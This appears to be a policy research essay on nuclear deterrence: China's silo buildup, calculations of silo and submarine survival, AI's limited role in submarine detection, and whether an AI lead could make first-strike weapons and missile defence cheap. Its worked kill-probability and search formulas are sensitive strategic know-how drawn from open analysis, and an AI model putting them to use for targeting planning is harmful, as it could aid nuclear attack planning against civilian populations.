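American officials have tended to take a more pessimistic view. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, who then commanded American nuclear forces, described China's expansion as a "strategic breakout". In its annual report of December 2025, the Pentagon called China's military buildup "historic" and warned that it made the United States increasingly vulnerable (Noury 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) quotes a prediction that China may reach parity with the United States within four or five years.

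So far, China's buildup does not look like an attempt to match the American arsenal. Even the 1,500 warheads that the Pentagon once projected for 2035 would be less than half of the present American stockpile. Early fears of a much larger force depended on assumptions about which missiles China would put in the silos. In 2021 the strategist Peter Huessy assumed DF-41 missiles with six to ten warheads each, which could have put some 2,300 warheads in 230 silos. The evidence now points to the smaller DF-31, which Kristensen and colleagues estimate carries one warhead. If every silo in the three fields held a single-warhead DF-31, China's whole ICBM force would carry about 600 warheads. If China were in a hurry to match the United States, it would probably have chosen the larger missile.

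In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a survey of this debate, Cheng (2025) also concludes that parity is probably not the goal. But Cheng warns that foreigners, and perhaps Chinese officials too, don't know Xi's reasons, and that the military writings scholars rely on may not reflect what the leadership thinks.

China could coerce the United States without matching the size of its nuclear arsenal. Zhao reports that American strategists expect Beijing to threaten nuclear escalation if it is losing a conventional war, most likely over Taiwan, to make the United States back down. The Pentagon thinks China is seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, which would suit limited strikes in the region. The silos are weaker evidence of such a plan, because the DF-31 is an intercontinental missile with a 425-kiloton warhead. They could still help indirectly, because China has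 less to fear from American nuclear threats during a war over Taiwan if it is confident that it can retaliate against American cities.

### Empty silos as decoys

Another early theory was that most of the silos would stay empty. Hot Air's *A second new nuclear missile base for China, and questions about strategy* (2021) describes a version in which China would shuttle 20 or more missiles among over 200 silos, much as the United States had planned for the MX. China may already use a few dummy silos. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists possible decoys alongside the five or six real silos in its notes on two older DF-5 brigades.

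But if China has loaded more than 100 silos, it has gone far beyond the 20 or so missiles of the original theory, and there are no public reports of crews moving missiles between silos. It seems more likely that China is filling the fields slowly as its factories produce missiles. In the meantime, the empty silos work as decoys, provided that the United States doesn't know which ones are empty. But American intelligence may have counted the loaded silos by watching crews load them, in which case it knows which ones hold missiles.

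### What the dates imply

Zhang and Zhao disagree about China's motives but give similar dates for its decision. Zhang places it in the reforms of 2015–16. Zhao thinks China was considering important changes by 2014 and regards Xi's 2016 visit to the Rocket Force's headquarters as a likely milestone. The timing of construction is consistent with these dates. Crews started building four silos at a missile training area in northern China in June 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area*. Work on the large silo fields began less than two years later.

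All of this happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and well before the AI systems that now worry nuclear planners. China was responding to accurate warheads, better satellites, missile defences and a hostile superpower, and it built missiles, trucks, silos and warheads. The silos therefore can't show how a state responds to AI-assisted counterforce. The government kept its command tightly centralised, and told a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2026 that this was still so.

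By Zhang's chronology, the response also took about ten years from the decision to the first hundred or so loaded silos, and nearly six of those years came after construction began. China had time for this because the threat was growing gradually, but there might be no time for such a response if a threat grew much faster.

### How many silos would survive

The effect of accuracy on a silo can be written in one line. If a warhead arrives and explodes, its chance of destroying the silo is

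p = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius/accuracy)²).

The lethal radius is the greatest distance at which the explosion would destroy the silo. Accuracy here means the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of all warheads land. The formula assumes that misses follow a bell curve of the same width in every direction. When the lethal radius equals the accuracy figure, p is 50 percent, because half of all warheads land within that distance. When the lethal radius is twice the accuracy figure, the exponent is 4 and p rises to 94 percent.

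Suppose the lethal radius is 250 metres and half the warheads land within 100 metres of their target. The ratio of these distances is 2.5, its square is 6.25, and p, the chance that an arriving warhead destroys its silo, is 98.7 percent. If one warhead in ten fails before it arrives, the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.987, or 88.8 percent. A silo then has an 11.2 percent chance of surviving one warhead and about a 1.25 percent chance of surviving two. About four of 320 silos would survive an attack with 640 warheads, two per silo.

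The table extends this example. The last column assumes that China makes its silos ten times more resistant to blast pressure, which would shrink the lethal radius from 250 to about 116 metres.

| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Silos left on average | Chance that none is left | Silos left if ten times harder |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 320 | 36 | Almost nil | 145 |
| 2 | 640 | 4 | 2% | 66 |
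| 3 | 960 | 0.4 | 64% | 30 |

Most of the four silos that survive in the second row do so because missiles fail. Even with perfect accuracy, both warheads would fail to arrive at one silo in a hundred, which leaves 3.2 silos. Better guidance would therefore destroy few additional silos, and AI that finds hidden targets doesn't help against silos in plain view. An attacker would gain more from using more reliable missiles and putting the two warheads aimed at each silo on different missiles. If both warheads were on the same missile, and missile failures caused the 10 percent loss, about 32 silos would survive.

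The real lethal radius depends on how hard China's silos are, and no public source gives a firm figure for their hardness. As with the MX silos, better accuracy could undo most of the benefit of hardening.

### The CSIS simulation

A more realistic estimate has to include mobile missiles and their movements before an attack. Wu (*Living with Uncertainty*, 2020) built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange and applied it to a hypothetical Soviet attack on China in 1984 and hypothetical American attacks in 2000 and 2010. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate had been, and remained, "far from assured".

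CSIS used the model to simulate American attacks on China's forces in 2025 and on a projected force in 2035. For the silos, CSIS took the accuracy of American submarine-launched warheads and the hardness of Chinese silos from earlier studies, and assumed that half of China's ICBMs in 2035 would carry warheads in peacetime. No silo was expected to survive in 2025, and at most two or three missiles were expected to survive in 2035. The simple calculation gives a similar answer, since about two of the four surviving missiles would be armed if half of all the missiles have warheads.

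The simulation follows Wu in assuming that China would move its mobile missile launchers from their garrisons to underground sites in a crisis. American sensors would have several chances to detect them on the way, with probabilities derived from Wu's study. CSIS also assumed that every mobile brigade in service or in development would have its full number of launchers by 2035. Very few launchers would survive an attack that caught them in their peacetime positions. More would survive if they were on high alert, but a strike in the 2030s could still leave no more than 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads in total.

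The estimate for the silos is hard to dispute unless China has made them much stronger than analysts think. The estimate for mobile launchers is much less certain because it depends on detection probabilities that nobody outside a few governments can check. Even after weeks of bombing, American and Israeli estimates of Iran's remaining launchers differed by a factor of two, and China is far larger and better defended. Kristensen and colleagues think it would be impossible to stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles, because it has so many tunnels scattered across its mountains. The simulation is consistent with this view, since 22 launchers survive. But CSIS points out that a salvo of under 30 warheads is within the range that supporters of larger American missile defences hope to intercept.

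Whether this would be enough depends on what China needs the surviving missiles for. Wu argues in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that China relies on "first strike uncertainty", which means keeping an enemy from being confident that a disarming attack would succeed completely. In the simple calculation, two warheads per silo have only a 2 percent chance of destroying all 320. If only half the silos hold armed missiles, the chance that no armed missile survives rises to about 13 percent, and the attacker would still have to find the mobile launchers. By this standard the new force deters quite well, even though the expected number of survivors is very small for a programme of this size.

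Wu adds that the uncertainty must be high enough to deter, which requires a judgement about American leaders. A president who believed in damage limitation might accept the risk of two or three missiles getting through if war already seemed unavoidable. China evidently lived with that possibility for decades. Its leaders may have decided that they could no longer tolerate it once the United States had gone from a distant rival to their main adversary.

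The silos would be much more useful if China could launch their missiles before an incoming attack landed, which is one reason the Pentagon links them to launch on warning.

### Using up the attacker's warheads

The number of warheads an attacker would have to use on the silos is a better argument for them than the number of silos that would survive, because a warhead aimed at a silo can't be used against anything else. Attacking the 320 new silos and the planned 48 DF-5 silos with two warheads each would take 736 warheads. Before 2020, when China had only 18 DF-5 silos, the same attack would have taken 36.

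CSIS assumes that the United States would also have to keep half of its deployed warheads in reserve to deter Russia, which leaves about 875 of the roughly 1,750 deployed in 2019. After attacking the silos, the United States would have about 140 left for China's 132 mobile ICBM launchers, its regional missiles, its command posts and its bomber and submarine bases. At six warheads per launcher, as in the earlier example of a single road, attacking the mobile ICBMs alone would take nearly 800.

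By this reasoning, the silos protect road-mobile launchers more than their own missiles. CSIS accepts this calculation and considers the need to deter two large arsenals the most glaring problem for an American attack. It doubts that conventional weapons could make up the shortfall, because cruise missiles can't reach the silo fields and the United States might already have used many of them in a war with China.

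An American president would also find an attack of this size much harder to contemplate than a strike on a few dozen targets, because it would clearly not be a limited operation. It would involve hundreds of nuclear explosions on Chinese soil, and explosions close enough to the ground could spread fallout hundreds of kilometres.

However, an adversary can offset this protection by adding warheads, as was also true of Carter's shelters. New START, the treaty that capped deployed American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, and the United States has many more warheads in storage. It could load some of them onto missiles that now carry fewer than they can hold. This would take time, and Russia might respond in kind, but adding 700 warheads would meet the extra demand for warheads created by China's new silos.

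An attacker might not need to hit every silo. If only 100 held missiles and the attacker knew which ones, 200 warheads would destroy all but one or two of them, and it would need none for the other 220 silos. Kristensen and colleagues expect the fields to significantly affect American strike plans but note that the United States wouldn't necessarily have to target all the silos at once. China can preserve most of the silos' benefit by loading every one or by hiding which ones it has loaded.

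The US nuclear reserve protects China only while Washington fears Russia enough to hold it back. China can't control that, and a Chinese planner has to consider a future in which it is no longer true.

### What a silo costs

China hasn't published what it spent on the silo fields. The only specific public estimate comes from Huessy, who wrote on the defence site Warrior Maven that 260 silos would cost about $31 billion without hardening, or about $120 million each, and that 355 missiles would cost another $45 billion. The article gives no method, and Huessy was arguing that China wanted a large coercive arsenal, so the estimate is little better than a guess.

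The cost estimate for China's silos also looks high. The full MX system would have cost about $9 million per shelter in 1982 dollars, or roughly $30 million today, including each shelter's share of the missiles, roads and transporters. A vertical silo for a large missile may cost more than a horizontal shelter, but China probably pays less for labour and land than the United States would have.

An attacker needs two warheads for each silo, so the cost-exchange ratio is above 1 only if a warhead costs more than half as much as a silo. That means more than $60 million per warhead at Huessy's silo price, or more than $15 million if a silo costs $30 million. A newly built warhead could easily cost that much once its share of a new missile and submarine is included. One taken out of storage and put back on an existing missile would almost certainly cost less. China's silos are therefore cost-effective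 against an attacker that has to build new missiles to match them, but not while the United States can draw on its reserve warheads.

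## Missile submarines and the claim that oceans will become transparent

A state that doubts its silos and mobile launchers would survive an attack can put more of its missiles on submarines. Lieber and Press did not estimate how far away a missile submarine can be detected, but that range largely determines how long a search takes and how many ships it needs. Some forecasters expect the range to grow enormously. Asia Times reports that the engineer David Stupples predicts AI and new sensors could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, much as radar exposed aircraft. According to an article from City St George's, a London university, networked machines will also leave even the quietest submarines with fewer places to hide.

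### Why submarines are hard to find

Seawater absorbs radio waves, so radar can't penetrate it, and even a powerful laser reaches only a few hundred metres down. Navies therefore rely mainly on sound to find submarines. Winter-Levy said on 80,000 Hours that only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and that a submarine adds very little of it to an ocean full of noise from ships.

Sound also bends as the water's temperature and depth change. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick 2025) reports measurements from the seabed slope east of Hainan, the island where China bases most of its missile submarines. A small change in direction there can change the loss of sound by 20 to 30 decibels, a hundredfold to thousandfold difference in power. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. These natural variations can affect detection range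 more than decades of work on quieter submarines have. *Climate change and military power* (2024) points out that they are also shifting, because a warming ocean carries sound differently.

A Chinese naval study estimated how far away American sonar could detect submarines in the Miyako Strait, one of China's main exits to the Pacific. An array of microphones towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km and a fast one at up to 49 km. A large array on the seabed would detect the slow submarine at 5 to 63 km. The strait is about 250 km wide. Nuclear submarines can be so hard to hear that a British and a French submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

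### How long a search would take

Stefanick works through a search that could apply to either Chinese or Russian waters. Five missile submarines each patrol a separate area of 600,000 square kilometres. Two American attack submarines, whose job is to hunt ships and other submarines, search each area. A hunter moves at 10 km/h and detects anything within 10 km, so it covers 200 square kilometres an hour. The time the pair needs to cover its area once is

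T = 600,000/(2 × 200) = 1,500 hours,

or about 63 days. That would be long enough to find a submarine that stayed still. A moving one may wander into water the hunters have already searched, so the chance of having found it after a time t is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T).

After 60 days, the hunters have a 62 percent chance of having found a given submarine, but only a 9 percent chance of having found all five. The table uses the same 60 days but varies the detection range.

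| Detection range | Days to cover each area once | Chance of finding one submarine | Chance of finding all five |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 km | 125 | 38% | 1% |
| 10 km | 63 | 62% | 9% |
| 20 km | 31 | 85% | 45% |
| 40 km | 16 | 98% | 90% |

The example favours the hunters by assuming that they know the patrol areas, never have a false alarm and meet no resistance. They would also have to follow each submarine they found until they had found the rest. Still, the table shows that a fourfold gain in range could make a disarming first strike much more plausible, even if the ocean did not become transparent.

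### What AI adds to listening

A gain of that size is hard to get from passive sonar, which only listens. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its power falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the range means detecting a signal a quarter as strong. A sonar can detect the weaker signal by listening for longer, but against steady noise it needs 16 times as long. In that time the submarine moves and the water changes. Longer arrays also help, but they need larger ships or more careful handling.

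AI can help detect submarines by recognising patterns that older software misses. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (*International Security*, 2026), Sanchez examined the technologies that feature most often in predictions of transparent oceans and found that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

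The finding about physical limits is better supported than the forecast. An earlier seminar abstract, Sanchez's *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (an SSBN is a missile submarine), bases its judgement of AI on algorithms in the unclassified literature. Navies may have better algorithms, and AI may improve a great deal over several decades.

However, even with a better algorithm, detecting fainter submarines means accepting more false alarms. Stefanick notes that published neural networks still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. They also need training data. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a London defence institute, were sceptical of Chinese articles claiming that an AI-run system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Such a system would need several layers of connected sensors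 and presumably a lot of data on the target submarines. A navy can collect such data far more easily in its own waters, so AI may help it catch intruders more than it helps the intruders find missile submarines.

### Active sonar

Active sonar sends out sound and listens for the echo, so it can detect a submarine that makes no noise. The Hudson Institute reports that low-frequency versions are now small enough for uncrewed boats to tow and can detect submarines at 100 miles (about 160 km) or more. Pimpale gives a lower range of 50 to 100 km.

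If the Hudson figure held everywhere, a ship moving at 20 km/h would search 6,400 square kilometres an hour. It could cover 30 million square kilometres of ocean in about 195 days, and 100 ships could do so in about two days. In theory, this threatens American submarines more than any satellite does.

In practice the range depends heavily on the water. A submarine can usually hear an active sonar from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine. It can then move away or rely on a hull coating that absorbs some of the sound. A hundred ships sending loud pulses across two oceans would also be impossible to hide, so the United States would have time to send out more submarines and disperse its bombers, or to attack the ships if a war had already begun.

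### Magnetism, radar and lasers

A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. Stefanick puts the usual detection range at about one kilometre and cites claims that new quantum sensors can reach six. Extending the range from one kilometre to six requires a sensor 216 times as sensitive, and reaching sixty would require another thousandfold improvement. A sensor that sensitive would also be easy to fool with decoys. Magnetic sensors are more useful for confirming a contact than for searching an ocean.

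Radar satellites can't detect a submerged submarine directly, but they can sometimes detect its wake, because the disturbed water may reach the surface some distance behind the submarine and change the pattern of small waves. In Chinese simulations, the chance of detection dropped sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, when the wind was strong, or when the radar's distance was large relative to its speed. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. Radar might work better against attack submarines that have to move quickly through shallow water, which would help a country guarding its own coast.

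A laser on a satellite could detect a submarine by timing the light that bounces back from it. Stefanick estimates that each pulse would need about one joule of energy. A satellite moving at 7 kilometres a second and firing three pulses for every 10 metres of travel would need about 2,000 pulses a second, which requires a 2-kilowatt laser. That would search only a strip about as wide as the submarine. Covering a swath 10 kilometres wide in the same detail would take about 1,000 such beams, or 2 megawatts.

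Clouds block the laser, and they cover 50 to nearly 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale answers that an attacker can wait for good weather, but the wait could be long. If an attacker has to find eight submarines scattered across two oceans, and each has a one-in-three chance of being under a clear sky, all eight would be under clear skies on about one day in 6,600, or once in 18 years.

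### Following submarines with drones

Underwater drones could in principle follow a submarine once something else had found it. A Chinese study calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel for 12 or 13 days at 9.3 km/h, covering about 2,780 km. American missile submarines stay on patrol for 77 days on average, so drones would have to replace one another at least six times per patrol. At 19 km/h, a drone's range would fall to 560 km and it would run out of power in little more than a day.

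Each drone also has to signal its replacement, which Stefanick assumes it can do from 10 km away. Nobody knows where the submarine will go, so replacements would have to wait every 10 km across 10 million square kilometres of ocean, which would take about 100,000 drones. Even at $1 million each, they would cost $100 billion, not counting those in transit or under repair. A signalling range of 50 km would reduce the number to 4,000, but the submarine could hear such a loud signal. A drone with a small nuclear reactor would last much longer, but making it quiet enough would raise its cost towards that of a crewed attack submarine.

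### Pimpale's case for combining them

Pimpale agrees that no single method would be decisive. Pimpale proposes combining radar satellites, laser satellites and drones with better sonar, and using AI to design the equipment and merge the data. A country with a large enough lead in AI might build the whole system in two to four years, while the defender would need at least five to seven years to field new submarines, even if AI did most of the design work. Pimpale also suggests hiding the preparations by modifying communications satellites such as Starlink's to pick up radar echoes.

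A laser can detect a submarine that is moving too slowly to leave a wake that radar can detect. But a slow submarine at great depth escapes both laser and radar, and adding satellites doesn't change that. The proposal therefore threatens Chinese and Russian submarines in shallow seas more than American ones in the deep ocean. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about ordinary technical progress, but gives more weight to the possibility that one side gains a large lead.

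The defender can also change patrol routes, send its submarines deeper, jam the radar or put decoys in the water, all much faster than it could build a new submarine. Pimpale's best reply is that finding most of the submarines may be enough if missile defences can stop the missiles fired by the rest. That depends on AI also making interceptors cheap.

### When the US Navy could find Soviet submarines

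The strongest evidence that missile submarines can become vulnerable comes from the Cold War. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarine-launched missiles had too short a range to reach most of the United States from home waters, so many Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy had laid lines of underwater microphones there, called SOSUS. In deep water, a layer can trap sound and carry it for hundreds of miles. SOSUS gave a submarine's rough position, and aircraft and attack submarines then searched for it. Soviet submarines were noisy enough that American ones could follow them without being heard.

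In the 1980s longer-range missiles allowed the Soviet Navy to keep its submarines in "bastions", waters close to home that its ships and aircraft could defend. At first the United States could still track them with towed sonar arrays and taps on Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

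This history shows that a government can trust its submarines when it shouldn't. But the American advantage depended on noisy targets and a large fleet of attack submarines to hunt them. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022. In 2021 an American general described Russia's newest attack submarines as nearly as quiet as American ones, and Russia's newest missile submarines may be only slightly louder. A submarine can't reliably follow another for weeks by sound alone unless it is much quieter and faster. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its old advantage over Russia or China.

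### Guarding one's own submarines

Geography affects how each country protects its submarines. American submarines sail directly into tens of millions of square kilometres of deep ocean, where they need little escort. Chinese and Russian bases are close to American allies who can watch the exits, so both countries keep their missile submarines mainly in bastions, which are defended waters near home. Hunters have a smaller area to search there, but they are exposed to mines, patrol aircraft and seabed sensors.

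Two searches then take place at once. One American hunter in a 600,000-square-kilometre area would take 125 days on average to find its target. Suppose the defender has ten sensors on the seabed, each able to detect the hunter within 5 km, about the best range for one type of active sonar in the Yellow Sea. A hunter moving at 10 km/h would come within range of one every 25 days on average. The chance that the defender finds the hunter first is

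(1/25)/(1/25 + 1/125) = 5/6,

or 83 percent. A hunter that finds its target early is still in danger, because the missile submarine can lead it past the sensors. American intelligence called this "delousing".

Decoys improve these odds further, and a loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine may be enough. Shallow water filters out the high frequencies that would help a listener tell a recording from a real submarine, and the hunter can't use active sonar to check without giving itself away. If the hunter hears a decoy every ten hours of searching and spends ten hours investigating each one, its search takes twice as long. Russia's Surrogat, an underwater drone with an advertised range of 1,400 km, can imitate a submarine and search for intruders.

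Bastions have drawbacks. The ships and aircraft guarding them can't do other work, and American attack submarines fighting a conventional war nearby might sink a missile submarine by mistake. The United States could also fight its way into a bastion. The Hudson Institute urges the US Navy to use its own decoys, jammers and drones against Chinese sensors, much as air forces suppress air defences.

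### What a submarine at sea costs

Submarines are very expensive compared with netting and dummy launchers. The United States expects to pay roughly $10 billion for each of its twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines. China could build more than 300 silos for the price of one such submarine, at the lower estimate of $30 million per silo.

A submarine also can't stay at sea all the time, because it needs repairs and its crew needs training. Britain and France each own four missile submarines to keep at least one on patrol. The United States normally has eight or nine of its 14 at sea, according to figures cited by Pimpale. At Columbia prices, each submarine at sea therefore costs about $16–18 billion at the American ratio and $40 billion at the British one, before wages, missiles and fuel. Few poorer nuclear states could afford a fleet like that.

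Hunting missile submarines is also expensive. An American attack submarine costs roughly half as much as a missile submarine, and Stefanick's example uses two for each target. If hunters and targets spend the same share of their time at sea, the attacker spends about as much as the defender, a cost-exchange ratio of about 1. For an American missile submarine with ten times as much ocean to hide in, the attacker would need 20 hunters and the ratio would be about 10. Halving the detection range by making the missile submarine quieter would double either ratio.

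Protecting the submarines a state already owns is the best bargain. In 2017 China announced a plan to spend 2 billion renminbi over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. This is about $300 million, or 3 percent of the price of one US Columbia-class submarine. AI could help by sorting the sensors' data.

### China's Type 094

China's Type 094 missile submarine is a hard case for the claim that submarines can provide a secure second strike, because it appears to be noisy. In 2009 American naval intelligence rated it easier to detect than Russia's Cold War-era Akula attack submarines. A Chinese source from the early 2000s gave its noise as 120 decibels. If that figure is comparable with the public estimate of 90 to 110 for the American Ohio class, the Chinese submarine emits 10 to 1,000 times as much sound power. Later versions are probably quieter,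 but nobody outside a few governments knows by how much.

James Fanell, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that even these submarines were not loud enough for the navy to be confident of finding them once a crisis had begun. He concluded that American submarines had to follow each one from the moment it left port. That would take up many of the roughly 25 American attack submarines in the Pacific, which would also have to protect aircraft carriers and sink Chinese ships in a war over Taiwan.

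The number of submarines on patrol may matter more than their noise. In 2022 the Pentagon said that China had probably begun near-continuous patrols with its six Type 094s, each able to carry 12 missiles. If only one is at sea, a surprise attack could destroy the other five in port, and ten hunters would have a 62 percent chance of finding the last one within 60 days. With five at sea, the chance of finding them all in that time would be 9 percent. China could send five to sea without building another submarine, but this would wear out crews and machinery faster, and China couldn't keep it up indefinitely.

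Longer-range missiles have already made Chinese patrols safer. The Pentagon thinks China has probably equipped the Type 094 with the JL-3, which has an estimated range of 9,000 to 10,000 km. At 10,000 km, the missile could reach much of the western United States from the South China Sea or the Bohai Gulf, so the submarines no longer need to slip past American and Japanese sensors into the Pacific. The Bohai is a poor hiding place, though, because its average depth is 18 metres and a missile submarine is about 13 metres in diameter. The deep part of the South China Sea is better, but it is some 500 km from the base on Hainan, a trip of more than two days at a quiet speed.

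On July 6, 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. Arms Control Wonk's *JL-3, You know me* (2026) identifies it as a JL-3 and notes that China usually tests its missiles over its own territory or waters. A Chinese expert quoted in *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (Guo and Liang, 2026) put the missile's range at over 8,000 km. Analysts at first assumed a Type 094 had launched it. In October the state news agency Xinhua said China's nuclear submarines had "reached the third generation" and had carried out the test. *China reveals advanced nuclear sub was used to test-fire missile* (2026) takes this to mean that a newer submarine fired the missile, though Xinhua didn't name the type.

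The same article reports satellite images of two new types of submarine launched in 2026. Horowitz (2026) told a congressional commission that China's undersea expansion was arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. So China is making an expensive but conventional response by quieting its submarines and building more of them while it fills its silos.

Patrols weaken central control in one respect. China can keep warheads in storage on land, but a submarine must carry them to be able to retaliate. Its crew also needs to receive the order to fire, and an attacker would try to destroy or jam the few radio systems that reach underwater. Beijing may therefore have to give naval officers more control over nuclear weapons than it gives missile crews on land, or accept that some submarines will not receive the order.

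## A large AI lead that makes the attacker's weapons cheap

Most countermeasures are cost-effective only while the attacker's weapons are expensive. If AI made those weapons far cheaper but left the defender's costs unchanged, adding silos, launchers and decoys might no longer help.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) argues that a large AI lead could make the attacker's weapons cheap by the mid-2030s. If so, a threatened state might be unable to restore its second strike cheaply. That is the most important premise in the argument that rivalry leads to delegation.

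### From cheaper engineering to a first strike

The scenario begins with either the United States or China well ahead in AI. The leader's AIs do almost all routine office work and programming, though they don't have to be superintelligent. One engineer can direct many of them while running the physical experiments. The AIs design parts, fit them together into working systems, plan production and write the documents that military customers require.

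A large AI lead lowers the price of satellites, missiles and interceptors, so the leader can afford several huge projects at once. Pimpale estimates that the leader could disarm its rival two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. Meanwhile, the rival can keep adding silos and launchers, but each one costs more than the leader spends to offset it.

The attack would come in peacetime and without warning. Most mobile launchers would be in garrison, and the bombers and most submarines would be at known bases, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from close to the coast could arrive in under ten minutes.

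Some weapons would still survive, so the plan depends on missile defence. America's present system would not be enough. It has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of stopping a warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance to 96 percent, but then the interceptors run out after 11 warheads, a small fraction of what one submarine can carry.

### How cheap an interceptor has to be

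The attacker strikes first and then needs interceptors to stop the missiles the defender fires back. In Pimpale's example, the defender adds a missile for $1 million and the attacker needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, a cost-exchange ratio of 10. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the ratio falls to 0.1.

The example leaves out decoys. There is no air in space to slow a light balloon, so it flies along with the heavy warhead, and the attacker has to destroy every object it can't rule out. Suppose a missile costs m and carries one warhead and n decoys, each costing d. If interceptors cost c and each object takes one, the ratio is

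(n + 1)c/(m + nd).

The table takes m as $1 million and d as $10,000, and shows the interceptor price at which the two sides spend equally.

| Decoys per missile | Break-even price, one interceptor per object | Fall needed from $10 million | Break-even price, two per object |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | 10-fold | $500,000 |
| 4 | $208,000 | 48-fold | $104,000 |
| 9 | $109,000 | 92-fold | $54,500 |
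| 19 | $59,500 | 168-fold | $29,750 |

Pimpale's $100,000 interceptor barely breaks even against nine decoys, and costs too much if each object takes two interceptors. But the attacker needs interceptors only for the missiles that survive its first strike. If the strike destroys 95 of 100 missiles on the ground, the attacker has to intercept five, though it also has to buy enough warheads to attack all 100.

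Good decoys may cost more than the table assumes. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* describes how slowly the United States developed them. By 1978 the country had spent $9.4 billion in 2024 dollars on a programme that covered decoys, jammers and manoeuvring warheads. In a Soviet test in 1961, the operators of an experimental defence could tell inflatable decoys from the real target. American decoys and chaff (clouds of radar-reflecting strips) were bulky and could triple the weight of a missile's payload. The Air Force therefore came to prefer extra warheads, which the other side has to intercept even if it can recognise them.

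These development costs are a serious obstacle for North Korea. Russia and China have already deployed such countermeasures, so they would mostly be paying to build more of them.

AI might also help tell warheads from decoys. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would push a light decoy slightly off course and leave a heavy warhead almost unaffected. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy replied that recognition software needs reliable data about decoys, which rivals have strong reason to hide. They could also stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the data.

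### Golden Dome and the cost of waiting in orbit

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, that includes interceptors in orbit. These would ram a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. Army Recognition points out that this would destroy the missile before it could release its decoys. But interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so only a few would be within reach of a launch site at any moment.

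The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system meeting the Golden Dome order's aims would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026), about $730 billion of that would buy only enough orbiting interceptors to stop about ten missiles. CBO assumes 7,800 interceptors in orbit at a time, and about 30,000 over 20 years because each lasts about five years. That works out at about $24 million per interceptor.

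The ground-based layers would not stop a large attack either. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* lists three sites with 60 long-range interceptors each. If these worked no better than today's and the system fired four at each object, all 180 would be used up after 45 objects. Four or five missiles carrying nine decoys each would be enough to do that.

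The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, disputes such estimates. According to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), Guetlein told lawmakers that outside groups simply multiply the cost of older systems. It is a fair objection, since Golden Dome is supposed to use cheaper designs. But Guetlein has also conceded that orbiting interceptors may be too costly to build. In August the general was appealing to Congress for money, as Novelly (2026), in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, reported. In October, Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) gave the system a narrower purpose than stopping a large arsenal. (Decapitation means killing a country's leaders.)

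Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculated what it would take to cover China's silos. Their results follow from comparing two areas. If M missiles launch together from a field of radius r, the number of interceptors needed in orbit is

N = M × S/(π(vt + r)²).

S is the area of the belt of Earth the satellites fly over, v is the interceptor's speed, and t is the time it has to reach the missile before the missile's engines burn out. For the 110 silos at Hami, S is about 345 million square kilometres. A DF-31 probably burns for about 190 seconds. If the system takes 30 seconds to detect the launch and release an interceptor, 160 seconds remain. At 4 km/s, the interceptor can cover about 1.39 million square kilometres in that time, so the attacker needs 248 satellites for each missile.

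The table extends this to faster-burning missiles. The "current" price is $4.3 million per satellite, including launch, which Lair and colleagues consider a best case for the state building the system. Pimpale forecasts a price of about $200,000.

| Missile burn time | Satellites for 110 missiles | Cost at the current price | Cost at Pimpale's price |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 190 seconds | 27,300 | $118 billion | $5.5 billion |
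| 100 seconds | 130,000 | $560 billion | $26 billion |
| 60 seconds | 575,000 | $2.5 trillion | $115 billion |

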